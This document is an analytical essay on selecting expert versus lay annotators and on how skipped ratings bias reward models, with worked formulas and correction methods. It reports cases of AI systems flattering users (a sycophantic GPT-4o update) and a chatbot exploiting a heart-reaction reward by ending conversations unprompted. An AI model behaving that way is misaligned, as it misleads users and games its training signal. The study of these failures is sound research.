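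Coyne warns against mixing the models carelessly. A project that recruits annotators to represent the community and then removes those who disagree with the designers defeats its own purpose. If a developer asks only whether a response is "harmful", some annotators will guess at company policy, others will report community standards and others will give their own view. A developer may also claim that the public made a decision that the designers controlled, which makes it harder to assign responsibility for any harm. Evidence and authority can sometimes work together. A jury's verdict carries weight both because it tends to be right and because the jurors are drawn at random from the public.

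Coyne recommends the evidence model for medication doses and the authority model for political controversies, even when the question has a factual answer. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. A representative panel could reasonably decide whether the chatbot should answer, but evidence should still determine any answer it gives.

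The chemotherapy question doesn't fit neatly into any of the models because the decision belongs to the patient, and neither oncologists nor a representative panel has authority over it. Annotators can still judge whether a response gives accurate odds and helps patients apply their own priorities.

### Differences that are not about accuracy

Fiction is a useful test of whether experts and other people have different preferences, because factual accuracy hardly matters. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of short passages in the style of well-known authors. An MFA-trained writer wrote one passage in each pair, and an AI model wrote the other.

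Based on the reported odds ratios, MFA-trained readers preferred the AI passage for writing quality about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57%, when the models worked only from instructions and examples. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the figures rose to 58% and 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same pattern in majority votes, where the gap between the groups fell from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. The gap therefore depends on the responses as well as the readers, so a developer would need to measure it again for each new model.

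MFA-trained readers tended to reject passages that software could identify as AI-written, partly because the passages contained clichés, which bothered general readers much less. The better choice of rater depends on the product. A publisher of literary fiction might want the MFA-trained readers' judgement, while the developer of a chatbot that writes bedtime stories might need the general readers'. The MFA-trained readers had also written the human passages, so they may have favoured a style their programmes teach, although nobody judged their own passages. General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality (a kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for MFA-trained readers), which could reflect varied tastes or the non-attitudes described earlier.

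The evidence from health communication is mixed. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that lay readers consistently preferred AI-written explanations, which scored lower on standards derived from experts. But in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated AI answers above those written by therapists.

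Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, found that lay satisfaction with AI replies was highest for cardiology, while clinicians rated endocrinology replies highest for quality and empathy. This is weak evidence that the two groups disagree, since lay satisfaction was 4.09 (standard error 0.14) for cardiology and 4.00 (standard error 0.19) for endocrinology.

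### The case for experts and the case for everyone else

Experts are most valuable when a response has a fault that makes it more appealing. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI replies to people describing their troubles on Reddit. Some replies endorsed the writer's interpretation of events, for instance by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Two clinically trained annotators and a group of lay annotators looked for this behaviour. By majority vote, the lay annotators caught 18 of the 30 cases that both clinicians had marked.

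Lay annotators also found replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those written in the role of a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend's replies endorsed more. The difference in endorsement was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations, so the similar helpfulness ratings are not surprising. The study didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and agreeing with a person who has suffered an injustice may be the right response. The clinicians agreed only moderately with one another about endorsement (kappa of 0.40).

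OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Users in small trials seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update, began withdrawing it three days later and described the launch as "the wrong call". The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's rules for its models, so in Coyne's terms they were extending the company's judgement more than supplying outside expertise.

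General annotators are the better choice when the standard is how ordinary people understand something. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) uses an earlier experiment in which lay people and legal professionals from elite law schools answered the same questions about contracts. Lay people tended to consider hidden fees unfair but still expect courts to enforce the contract, while the legal professionals answered differently. Lawyers' greater legal knowledge makes them worse raters when a developer wants to know how customers would understand a contract.

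Supporters of expert annotators can reply that "general" annotators are not one group either. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) compared two fictional chatbots, Verity and Max, in urban India. Among participants with more education, 64% preferred Verity, compared with 28% of those with less. A general crowd could therefore favour either chatbot, depending on who signs up.

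Saunders also answers the demographic objection by arguing that organisers can choose a more varied panel of experts, and that one skilled advocate may be enough to get a neglected view heard. Random panels also leave out children and future generations, whose interests experts may raise. These points support giving experts a voice but not the final decision, and Saunders suggests roles such as commenting on draft laws. Similarly, experts could write objections for a representative group of annotators to read before choosing, though annotators who depend on this advice may simply follow it.

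### Splitting an item into parts

A developer can have different kinds of annotators judge different qualities of the same item. Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality, with its own annotators and instructions. Similarly, in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), patient actors rated the conversation and specialist physicians rated the treatment plan.

In *Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification*, Yang, Cherian and Vucetic (2024) divided the rating between an expert and lay people. They used 40 sentences from radiology reports, each with four AI-written simplifications. A radiologist judged whether the simplifications were correct and complete, and eight students with no medical training judged whether they were clear. The researchers reasoned that lay people can't check the facts and that experts find it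 hard to imagine not knowing what they know, a bias called the curse of knowledge.

The radiologist's correctness scores and the students' preferences favoured different methods. The simplest prompt scored highest for correctness (4.73 out of 5), but the students liked its output least for 32 of the 40 sentences. Their favourite method scored 4.63 for correctness. The radiologist found eight factual errors among the 80 simplifications from the two methods that revised their own output. One was the claim that a patient's kidneys were not functioning well, which the scan could not show.

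However, the students may not have been needed to judge clarity, because the radiologist's average scores for how easily lay people would understand each simplification put the four methods in the same order as the students' ratings did. The students were more useful as test subjects. When they were highly confident about how serious a condition was, they matched the radiologist's assessment only 55.5% of the time. Asking lay annotators what a response means may therefore reveal more than asking whether it is clear. With one radiologist and eight computer science students, the study is too small to settle either point.

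Separate scores can also conflict. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated the accuracy of AI replies to medical questions, and ten lay people rated how easy the replies were to understand. ChatGPT's more accurate replies tended to be harder to understand. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that higher empathy ratings have sometimes accompanied greater potential for harm.

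The developer then has to decide how much each score counts. Suppose a clear response with one tenfold dosing error gets 5 out of 10 for accuracy, because everything else in it is right, and 9 for clarity. A correct but dense response gets 9 for accuracy and 4 for clarity. The dangerous response has the higher average, 7 to 6.5. It would be safer to reject any response with a dangerous error before comparing clarity. Asking for a single overall rating doesn't avoid the problem, because each annotator then weighs accuracy against clarity privately.

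Some qualities, such as readability and accuracy, are also hard to separate. One simplification in the radiology study changed "probably simple cysts" to "cysts", which is easier to read because it leaves out the doubt. Some judgements about tone also call for experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a reply dismissed or validated someone's feelings, while experts never disagreed in that way about the same conversations.

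Splitting should also reduce skipping, because an annotator could decline one part of an item and rate the rest. For the chemotherapy question, an oncologist could check the survival figures and let patients judge what is worth enduring. For assisted dying, a lawyer could check the claims about current law, and a representative panel could decide whether the chatbot should take a side. Coyne cites a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues as evidence that separate ratings for each quality work better than overall ones. None of the studies above trained a reward model on parts rated by different groups, so they don't test whether assigning the parts to different people helps.

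## How unrated items bias a reward model

An unrated comparison adds nothing to the loss, so a reward model learns only from the people who answered. If their preferences differ from those of the people who skipped, the model learns the wrong reward difference, and more ratings collected in the same way won't correct it.

### The log-odds shift

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer response A, counting those who would prefer it if they had to choose. People who prefer A answer at a rate s_A, and people who prefer B answer at a rate s_B. Ratings for A then come from p × s_A of the pool and ratings for B from (1 − p) × s_B, which gives:

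observed odds of A = [p / (1 − p)] × (s_A / s_B)

observed log-odds = true log-odds + ln(s_A / s_B)

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward difference, so the fitted difference is wrong by ln(s_A/s_B).

Suppose 100 annotators are split evenly between two responses, A and B. If 80% of those who prefer A answer and 40% of those who prefer B do, the developer gets 40 ratings for A and 20 for B, a 67–33 split. The reward model then learns a reward difference of ln 2, or 0.69, between two responses that people like equally. With 10,000 annotators and the same answer rates, the split would still be 67–33.

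The error depends only on the ratio of the two groups' answer rates. Rates of 8% and 4% produce the same error as 80% and 40%. If both rates are 40%, there is no error, so a high skip rate doesn't prove that the ratings are biased. A low skip rate does limit the error, because if at least 90% of each group answers, the error can't exceed ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11.

Statisticians have long known this result from studies that deliberately oversample one outcome. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. A researcher can save work by keeping every war and an equal number of peaceful records, which raises the log-odds of war by 5.67. King and Zeng remove the shift by subtracting

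ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the true share of wars and ȳ is their share in the sample. With τ = 1/2 and ȳ = 2/3, the formula gives the 0.69 in the example above.

A developer doesn't know τ, the true share of people who prefer A. An observed split of 67–33 could come from a true split of 50–50 if people who prefer A answer twice as often as people who prefer B, from 67–33 if both groups answer at the same rate, or from 80–20 if people who prefer A answer half as often.

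Feedback from chatbot users suggests how large the ratio can get. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system that appeared to satisfy users 34% of the time, but 83% after correction. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to respond about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones to produce that gap. This example comes from an earlier publication on the researchers' own method, and the 83% is an estimate.

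The public test was a simulation that used GPT-4's scores as users' true opinions. The average of the simulated feedback missed the true satisfaction rate by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with little outside information about response rates still missed it by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rate fit the same counts.

Users don't always lean towards complaint. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, suggests that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic exchanges, though it did not measure this. Paid annotators skip far less than users do, so their ratio may be much closer to 1.

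### When the shift disappears

If skipping doesn't depend on the preference for a given annotator, prompt and set of responses, then s_A equals s_B and the shift is zero. This is the "missing at random" case. Ratings can also be missing not at random without distorting the rewards, depending on how the preference affects skipping.

Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, worked out the conditions for epidemiology, where researchers often drop incomplete records before relating an exposure to a disease. Their results carry over because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences. In large samples, and if the model has the right form:

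- Dropping records causes no bias if the gaps depend only on the inputs.
- If the gaps depend only on the outcome, they shift the model's constant term and leave the other coefficients intact.
- If they depend on the outcome and the exposure together, they generally bias the estimated effect of the exposure.

For preference data, the outcome is whether the first response wins. Annotators who prefer the first response may be more likely to answer, because they can decide before they finish reading. The standard Bradley–Terry formula has no constant term to absorb this effect, but random ordering cancels it, because each response comes first half the time and its gains in first place offset its losses in second.

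Random ordering doesn't help if skipping depends on what kind of response the annotator prefers. If 80% of people who prefer the longer response answer, but only 60% of people who prefer the shorter one do, the longer response's reward relative to the shorter one rises by ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. This increase can't be distinguished from a real preference for length in the reward model's training data.

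Skipping close calls also biases the reward model, because raters who prefer the weaker response are more likely to see the pair as close and skip it. Discarding ties exaggerated the reward difference in the earlier example for the same reason.

The bias also depends on how the reward model is fitted. Some developers train on numerical scores instead of comparisons. According to *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, gaps in the data that depend only on the outcome generally bias the coefficients of a linear regression, but not those of a logistic regression. If annotators tend to skip responses they would score badly, a reward model fitted to the scores by linear regression will generally underestimate how much a flaw lowers the score.

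### One hundred comparisons

Skipping can also change who supplies the ratings. In this hypothetical example, 100 people compare a correct and a dangerous answer to the warfarin question:

- 30 are experts, who prefer the correct answer 90% of the time.
- 20 are overconfident non-experts, who prefer it 20% of the time, perhaps because the dangerous answer sounds more assured.
- 50 are unsure, and prefer it 50% of the time.

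If everyone must answer, the correct response gets 27 + 4 + 25 = 56 votes. Different skip rules give these results:

| Who skips | Ratings | Share for the correct answer | Reward difference | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (forced ratings) | 100 | 56% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The unsure | 50 | 62% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| All non-experts | 30 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.61 |

The last row has the fewest ratings but the strongest evidence, since its reward difference is 3.6 times its standard error, compared with 1.2 times for forced ratings.

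The size of the difference matters because a reward model adds up what it has learned about a response. If annotators prefer neat formatting 60% of the time, formatting adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the score. After forced ratings, a neatly formatted dangerous answer would outscore a plain correct one (0.41 for formatting against 0.24 for correctness), but the correct answer would score higher if unsure annotators had skipped the item.

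Most of the improvement comes from removing the 20 overconfident people, who are unlikely to use a skip button because they think they know the answer. Experts may also skip, for instance because they see complications that others miss. If the unsure and half the experts skip, the correct answer gets 50% of the remaining votes and has no advantage. If two-thirds of the experts skip, its share falls to 43% and the reward model scores the dangerous answer 0.27 higher.

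Within each group, skipping was unrelated to which answer a person preferred, yet the learned difference ranged from 0.24 to 2.20. The condition for avoiding this shift assumes a known annotator, but the standard reward model averages over whoever answered. Bartlett and colleagues describe the same problem in models that leave out a factor that changes the effect of an exposure. Dropping records from such a model's data changes the mix of people it averages over.

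Whether the change counts as bias depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the aim is to learn what all 100 people would choose, 56% is the right figure and the other two are biased. If the aim is to identify the safe answer, forced ratings are the least useful of the three.

### Subjects with few ratings or none

Even if raters' preferences don't affect whether they answer, uneven skipping leaves some subjects with few ratings. For a pair with a true reward difference of 1.10, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.23 with 100 ratings and 1.03 with five. With no ratings, the model has to extrapolate from other pairs.

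Extrapolation depends on the model having the right form. A simple reward model might have only one number for the value of length. On everyday questions, 75% of annotators prefer the longer response, and on cardiology questions 75% prefer the shorter one, so the true values of length are +1.10 and −1.10. If 80% of ratings concern everyday questions and the rest concern cardiology, the longer response wins 65% of all comparisons and the model learns +0.62. If annotators then skip half the cardiology items for reasons unrelated to their preferences, the model learns +0.82. The skipped items increase the model's error on cardiology even though the remaining cardiology ratings are representative.

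*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a similar case for direct preference optimization, with three possible responses and a language model too limited to represent the true rewards exactly. If comparisons between the first two responses greatly outnumber the rest, training moves the model in the right direction. With other proportions, training can move it the wrong way or not at all, even with unlimited data, comparisons of every pair and exact minimisation of the loss.

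Real reward models are large neural networks that can represent different rules for different subjects, so this problem should be milder for them. Bartlett and colleagues likewise expect only small biases when a model is nearly right. But a network can learn a separate rule for cardiology only from cardiology ratings. If there are none, many rules for cardiology fit the data equally well, and which one the network learns depends on details of the network and its training.

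Testing the reward model may not reveal the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking accuracy on comparisons held back from training, along with calibration and the behaviour of the trained system. If the held-back comparisons come from the same annotators under the same skip rule, they will lack the same subjects. A reward model could then score well on the test even if it cannot judge answers about heart valves.

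### When each group rates only its own prompts

Expertise routing fills gaps in specialist subjects but can introduce another kind of bias. If cardiologists rate all the cardiology prompts and generalists rate all the others, the developer can't tell whether a difference in the ratings comes from the raters or the prompts.

Suppose cardiologists prefer the shorter response 62% of the time on cardiology, and generalists prefer it 38% of the time on everyday questions. Perhaps cardiology questions call for short answers, or perhaps cardiologists like short answers to everything. Both explanations fit the observed ratings, but they disagree about the combinations that nobody observed:

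| Share preferring the shorter response | If the subject explains it | If the annotators' taste explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists on cardiology (observed) | 62% | 62% |
| Generalists on everyday questions (observed) | 38% | 38% |
| Generalists on cardiology (never observed) | 62% | 38% |
| Cardiologists on everyday questions (never observed) | 38% | 62% |

More ratings of the kinds already collected won't show how a group would rate prompts it never rates. That requires overlap, the causal inference term for every group having some chance of rating every kind of prompt. Overlap fails if a group has zero probability of either being assigned a kind of prompt or responding to it. Routing makes the assignment probability zero for the groups it excludes. Under random assignment, the response probability is still zero for generalists who always skip cardiology prompts.

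A standard reward model receives the prompt but not the annotator's identity, so it will attribute the whole difference to the subject. The language model will then learn to give short answers to cardiology questions, including those from patients who would prefer a longer explanation.

This does no harm if the developer wants the reward model to follow cardiologists' preferences on cardiology. Their ratings then measure those preferences directly, and the developer doesn't need to know how generalists would have rated the same responses. It does harm when the developer wants the specialists' knowledge but not their taste, or when the reward model applies what it learned to other subjects. For instance, it might favor the cardiologists' preferred style on a question about kidney disease because the question resembles the prompts they rated.

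Differences in reliability cause similar confusion. If cardiologists have a reliability (β) of 2 and generalists have 0.5, the same true reward difference of 1 appears as 2 in cardiology and 0.5 elsewhere. Unless both groups rate some of the same items, the developer can't tell whether cardiology responses differ more in quality or cardiologists are better at distinguishing them. Training would then push the language model harder on cardiology than on other subjects, even though the true reward differences are equal.

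The ambiguity follows from the arithmetic alone. Its practical importance depends on how much the groups' tastes differ, and the study of fiction described earlier suggests that they can differ widely.

User feedback has even less overlap between raters, because people mostly rate answers to their own prompts. If people who like cheerful replies also tend to ask for certain kinds of help, a reward model trained on their feedback could treat cheerfulness as a requirement of those tasks.

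### When silence counts as dislike

Developers who train models on user feedback often have no explicit negative ratings, so they count a missing rating as negative. Training then treats the unrated response as a bad one instead of leaving it out of the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports the results when Meta did this with its chatbot, Meta AI.

Users of Meta AI can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers built a dataset of one million examples, labelled 1 if the message got a heart and 0 if it didn't, and trained a model called P[Love] to predict the label.

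The researchers increased the share of messages with hearts in the dataset to 10%, which raises the log-odds of a heart by 4.71 under King and Zeng's formula. If they chose the messages without hearts at random, the shift is the same for every response, so it doesn't change which responses score highest.

Differences in how often users react to various kinds of response are more serious. A heart requires two things:

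P(heart) = P(user likes the response) × P(user gives a heart, if they like it)

In a hypothetical example, 60% of users approve of a justified refusal and 60% like a friendly goodbye. If one in 10,000 of those who approve of the refusal gives it a heart, and one in 500 of those who like the goodbye does, goodbyes will get 20 times as many hearts. P[Love] would learn a difference of about ln 20, or 3.0, between two responses that people like equally. This is the same shift as before, except that the rates now depend on the kind of response.

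Han and colleagues observed that P[Love] sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users tend not to react positively even to appropriate refusals. Filtering such examples out of the training data with a small safety classifier reduced the bias only marginally. A likely reason is that deleting unrewarded refusals doesn't supply the missing positive ratings. The researchers kept the data and relied on a separate reward model for safety. They do not report how often P[Love] penalised refusals or how much filtering helped.

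Hearts were also concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

P[Love] was still a good model by ordinary measures. It scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. It accurately predicted what users would click on, which is different from what they found correct or useful.

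A simulation by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, gives a clearer measure of the damage, because it starts from known preferences. The researchers turned the ratings in three public datasets into "like" or "dislike" and gave each response a chance of getting a reaction that depended on the true label. A response counted as positive only if the simulated user liked it and reacted. They then trained one reward model that treated silence as dislike and another that estimated why each response got no reaction. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each one explained (R²):

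| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Reasons for silence modelled |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 79% |

On UltraFeedback, the gap between the two models was about 65 percentage points when 10% of satisfied users reacted and about 10 points when 90% did. Treating silence as dislike therefore does the most harm when feedback is rarest. Meta's rate of 0.1% was far below any in this simulation, though it is a share of all messages, including those that users disliked.

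The researchers also tried to separate two sources of error: mislabelled liked responses and variation in how often responses get a reaction. Correcting only one gave results between the two columns above. But the paper's text contradicts its table on which partial version corrects which error, so the experiment doesn't show which error matters more.

These results don't apply directly to paid annotators who compare two responses and may skip, because their skips don't count as dislikes.

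### What optimisation does with the gaps

A reward model that is accurate on average can still provide a poor training signal for a language model. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of RLHF that optimisation can concentrate on responses whose rewards are too high. As the language model changes, it may also produce responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, so the reward model has had few examples from which to learn how to score them.

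Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good answers, and training favours the one that the reward model scores highest. Fifteen are of a familiar kind, and the random errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The other is of a kind that annotators rarely rated, and the error in its score has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the unfamiliar answer gets the highest score about 36% of the time, almost six times as often as it would if all the scores were equally reliable. Training then makes that kind of answer more common, although it is no better than the others.

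When a whole subject lacks ratings, all 16 answers have large errors. The next table assumes that true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 1, and measures the top-scoring answer against the average one:

| Standard deviation of the reward error | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5.58 | 0.56 |

A developer who watches only the score would think the model had improved most in the subject where it had improved least. When errors are random, answers still improve somewhat. But if the reward model has learned from other subjects to favour a confident tone, and confident cardiology answers are more often wrong, optimisation could make cardiology answers worse.

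Meta's experiment shows optimisation exploiting voluntary feedback in a real product. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights on P[Love]. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from users:

| | No weight on P[Love] | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
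| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The first two rows come from live use, and the last three from fixed sets of test prompts.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often give one when ending a conversation. The chatbot learned to end conversations itself, and the most heavily optimised version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent this.

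The bias against refusals had a smaller visible effect. Safety violations rose by just over one percentage point, and refusals of acceptable requests barely changed. The separate safety reward may have limited this effect, but the researchers did not test a version without it.

The goodbyes show that a language model can exploit the circumstances in which people choose to give feedback. They are weaker evidence about sparsely rated responses, because goodbyes were common among the messages with hearts. The training data may have contained few unwanted goodbyes in the middle of a conversation, which would have left P[Love] to extrapolate, but the paper doesn't report this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar failure in which a reward model accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. Optimisation exploited that error too, but the paper doesn't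 trace it to missing ratings either.

The simulation by Wang and colleagues comes closer to showing how missing feedback leads to a worse language model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reward models that had learned from the simulated reactions from PKU-SafeRLHF, then had another language model judge its safety. When the reward model's training counted silence as dislike, Qwen scored 0.84 on the HarmBench safety test and 0.77 on the WildGuardMix safety test. When the training accounted for the reasons for silence, the scores were 0.93 and 0.88. Only the reward model's training method was meant to differ, so its errors did carry through to the language model's behaviour. The experiment did not include human annotators who skip comparisons, so applying its result to them is an inference.

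## Correcting for unrated items

A developer who knows how likely each rating was to be submitted can give more weight to the less likely ones and train the reward model as if nobody had skipped. This works when the recorded data explain why raters skipped items. When skipping depends on the ratings that raters would have given, the developer needs stronger assumptions or new data.

### Inverse propensity weighting

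Inverse propensity weighting divides the loss on each observed rating by the probability of observing it. If a developer planned to collect N ratings, the formula is:

weighted loss = (1/N) × Σ Oₖ × lossₖ / Pₖ

Oₖ is 1 if rating k exists and 0 if it doesn't, and Pₖ is the rating's propensity. The method comes from survey sampling. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) used it to train and test recommender systems.

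We can show that the formula is unbiased by treating each rating as fixed, whether or not anyone ever gives it, so that only Oₖ varies. The average value of Oₖ is Pₖ, so the average value of Oₖ/Pₖ is 1. The expected weighted loss is therefore (1/N) × Σ lossₖ, the loss the developer would have had with every rating present.

Suppose a dataset has 800 everyday items and 200 cardiology items. The longer response is better on 75% of the everyday items and 25% of the cardiology items, or 65% overall. Annotators rate 90% of the everyday items and 30% of the cardiology ones:

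| | Everyday | Cardiology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Ratings | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Wins for the longer response | 540 | 15 | 555 |
| Wins divided by propensity | 600 | 50 | 650 |

Without weights, the longer response wins 71% of the ratings (555/780). With weights, it wins the correct 65%.

The proof requires every Pₖ to be above zero (the overlap condition described earlier), because no weight can recover ratings that had no chance of being given.

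The propensities also have to be accurate. According to Schnabel and colleagues, they are known when the system controls which ratings appear, but have to be estimated when users choose what to rate. An annotation platform has to estimate only the probability that an annotator responds, using facts such as the item's subject and the annotator's training.

Those facts may not be enough. In an earlier example, annotators split evenly between two responses, but 80% of those who preferred A answered and only 40% of those who preferred B did. The correct weights are 1.25 for each A rating and 2.5 for each B rating, which turn the observed 40 and 20 ratings into 50 and 50. A platform that knows only that 60% of annotators answered would give every rating a weight of 1.67, and the split would stay at 67–33.

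With known propensities, the method can correct large errors. Schnabel and colleagues took film data in which they knew every rating, revealed about 5% of it with known probabilities, and compared two sets of predictions. The true average errors of the two sets were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Unweighted averages over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. The weighted averages matched the true errors. A developer who tests a reward model on held-back comparisons could weight them the same way.

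### Rare ratings and large weights

Weighting removes bias but adds noise. If annotators rated only 1% of the cardiology items in the example above, they would produce two ratings on average, each with a weight of 100. Changing one of those verdicts would move the overall estimate by 10 percentage points.

A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted ratings that would give about the same precision:

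effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With a 30% response rate on cardiology, the 780 ratings are worth about 643. With a 1% rate, 722 ratings are worth about 48.

Mistakes in small propensities also matter more. An estimate of 2% instead of 1% cuts the weight from 100 to 50, while an estimate of 91% instead of 90% barely changes the weight.

Developers can cap the weights, which limits the noise but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 10 and a 1% response rate, the estimate in the example would average 60.5% instead of 65%, because the two cardiology ratings would stand for only 20 items instead of 200. Developers can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Schnabel and colleagues note that this often reduces noise but adds a small bias. It helps when estimating an average, but it doesn't change which model minimises the training loss,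 because it divides every candidate's loss by the same number.

### Doubly robust estimation

A developer can also predict the missing ratings, for instance with an AI judge, and use the observed ratings to correct the predictions. Doubly robust estimation combines this with weighting. Celentano and Wainwright (2023), in *Challenges of the inconsistency regime*, give the standard formula, where yₖ is the rating and mₖ the prediction:

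estimate = (1/N) × Σ [mₖ + Oₖ × (yₖ − mₖ) / Pₖ]

The first term uses the prediction for every item. The second takes the prediction errors on rated items and weights them to represent the errors on all items. If the predictions are right, these errors average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the propensities are right, so are the weights, and the second term corrects for any error in the predictions.

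In the running example, suppose the developer has the correct prediction and propensity for everyday items but may be wrong about cardiology, where the true values are 25% and 30%:

| Predicted wins for the longer response, cardiology | Assumed propensity, cardiology | Estimate for all items |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 65% |
| 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 67.5% |

Only the last row differs from the true 65%. Celentano and Wainwright explain that the error is roughly proportional to the product of the two models' errors. Here the prediction for cardiology is 25 points too high, and the wrong propensity leaves half of that uncorrected. Cardiology makes up a fifth of the items, so the overall estimate is 2.5 points too high.

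The protection disappears when both models are poor. Celentano and Wainwright study data with so many recorded variables that neither model becomes accurate, even as the dataset grows. The usual doubly robust estimate can then stay biased at any sample size. A specialist subject with few ratings and thousands of text features could have the same problem. Even in easier settings, the method is often less precise than relying on good predictions alone. It also assumes that ratings are missing at random, so it would not fix the 67–33 split above.

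### Weighting crowd labels

Ueda and colleagues tested inverse propensity weighting on labels from crowd workers. In their version of majority voting, each vote is weighted by 1 divided by the probability that the worker labels that item, so frequent labellers get less weight. They had no record of these probabilities, so they estimated them from which workers had labelled which items, assuming that a few hidden factors explain the pattern.

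Whether this helps depends on whether frequent workers are better or worse than the rest. With two labels per item, the results on four real datasets were:

| Task | Correlation between answering often and being right | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | −0.384 | 76.9% | 80.9% |
| Order of events | −0.377 | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Meaning of a word | 0.062 | 97.3% | 97.9% |
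| Sentiment | 0.097 | 88.2% | 88.0% |

Weighting helped most in the two datasets where frequent workers were less accurate. In both, some frequent workers were right only about half the time on questions with two options, as if they were guessing for the money, so answering often was a sign of carelessness.

Weighting can also improve results most easily when each item has two labels. If the two workers disagree, a majority vote ties, and the weights break the tie in favour of the worker who answers less often. With eight labels per item, the gain on the first dataset shrank to about one point (89.6% to 90.8%).

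More labels also let a platform measure accuracy instead of inferring it from frequency. With five labels per item on the same dataset, the weighted vote was right on 86.7% of items, about three points below unweighted Dawid–Skene. But when the researchers added colluding workers, who all gave the same random answers, Dawid–Skene's accuracy fell sharply, and weighting improved it.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 20 workers and 100 items, in which they set the correlation and knew the true propensities. Weighting beat a plain majority vote when frequent workers were less accurate, but did worse when they were more accurate. It also did worse when there was no correlation, presumably because unequal weights add noise without removing any error.

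Ueda and colleagues warn that a platform usually can't know in advance which case it faces, because measuring the correlation requires the true labels. Gold questions would give a rough estimate if they covered the subjects people skip.

### What weighting does to competent skipping

If annotators skip what they can't judge, the people who answer most often on a subject are the ones who know it. In the simulation, weighting made the results worse in this case.

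Suppose 30 cardiologists and 70 generalists receive the warfarin question. The cardiologists pick the correct answer 90% of the time, and 90% of them respond. The generalists guess, and 20% of them respond. Inverse propensity weights are then 1.11 for a cardiologist and 5 for a generalist:

| Rule | Share for the correct answer | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must answer | 62% | 0.49 |
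| Skipping allowed, no weights | 76% | 1.17 |
| Skipping allowed, annotators weighted | 62% | 0.49 |

Weighting reproduces the result of forced ratings, as expected from the proof. The developer lets people skip items but then cancels the benefit by giving the remaining guesses five times the weight.

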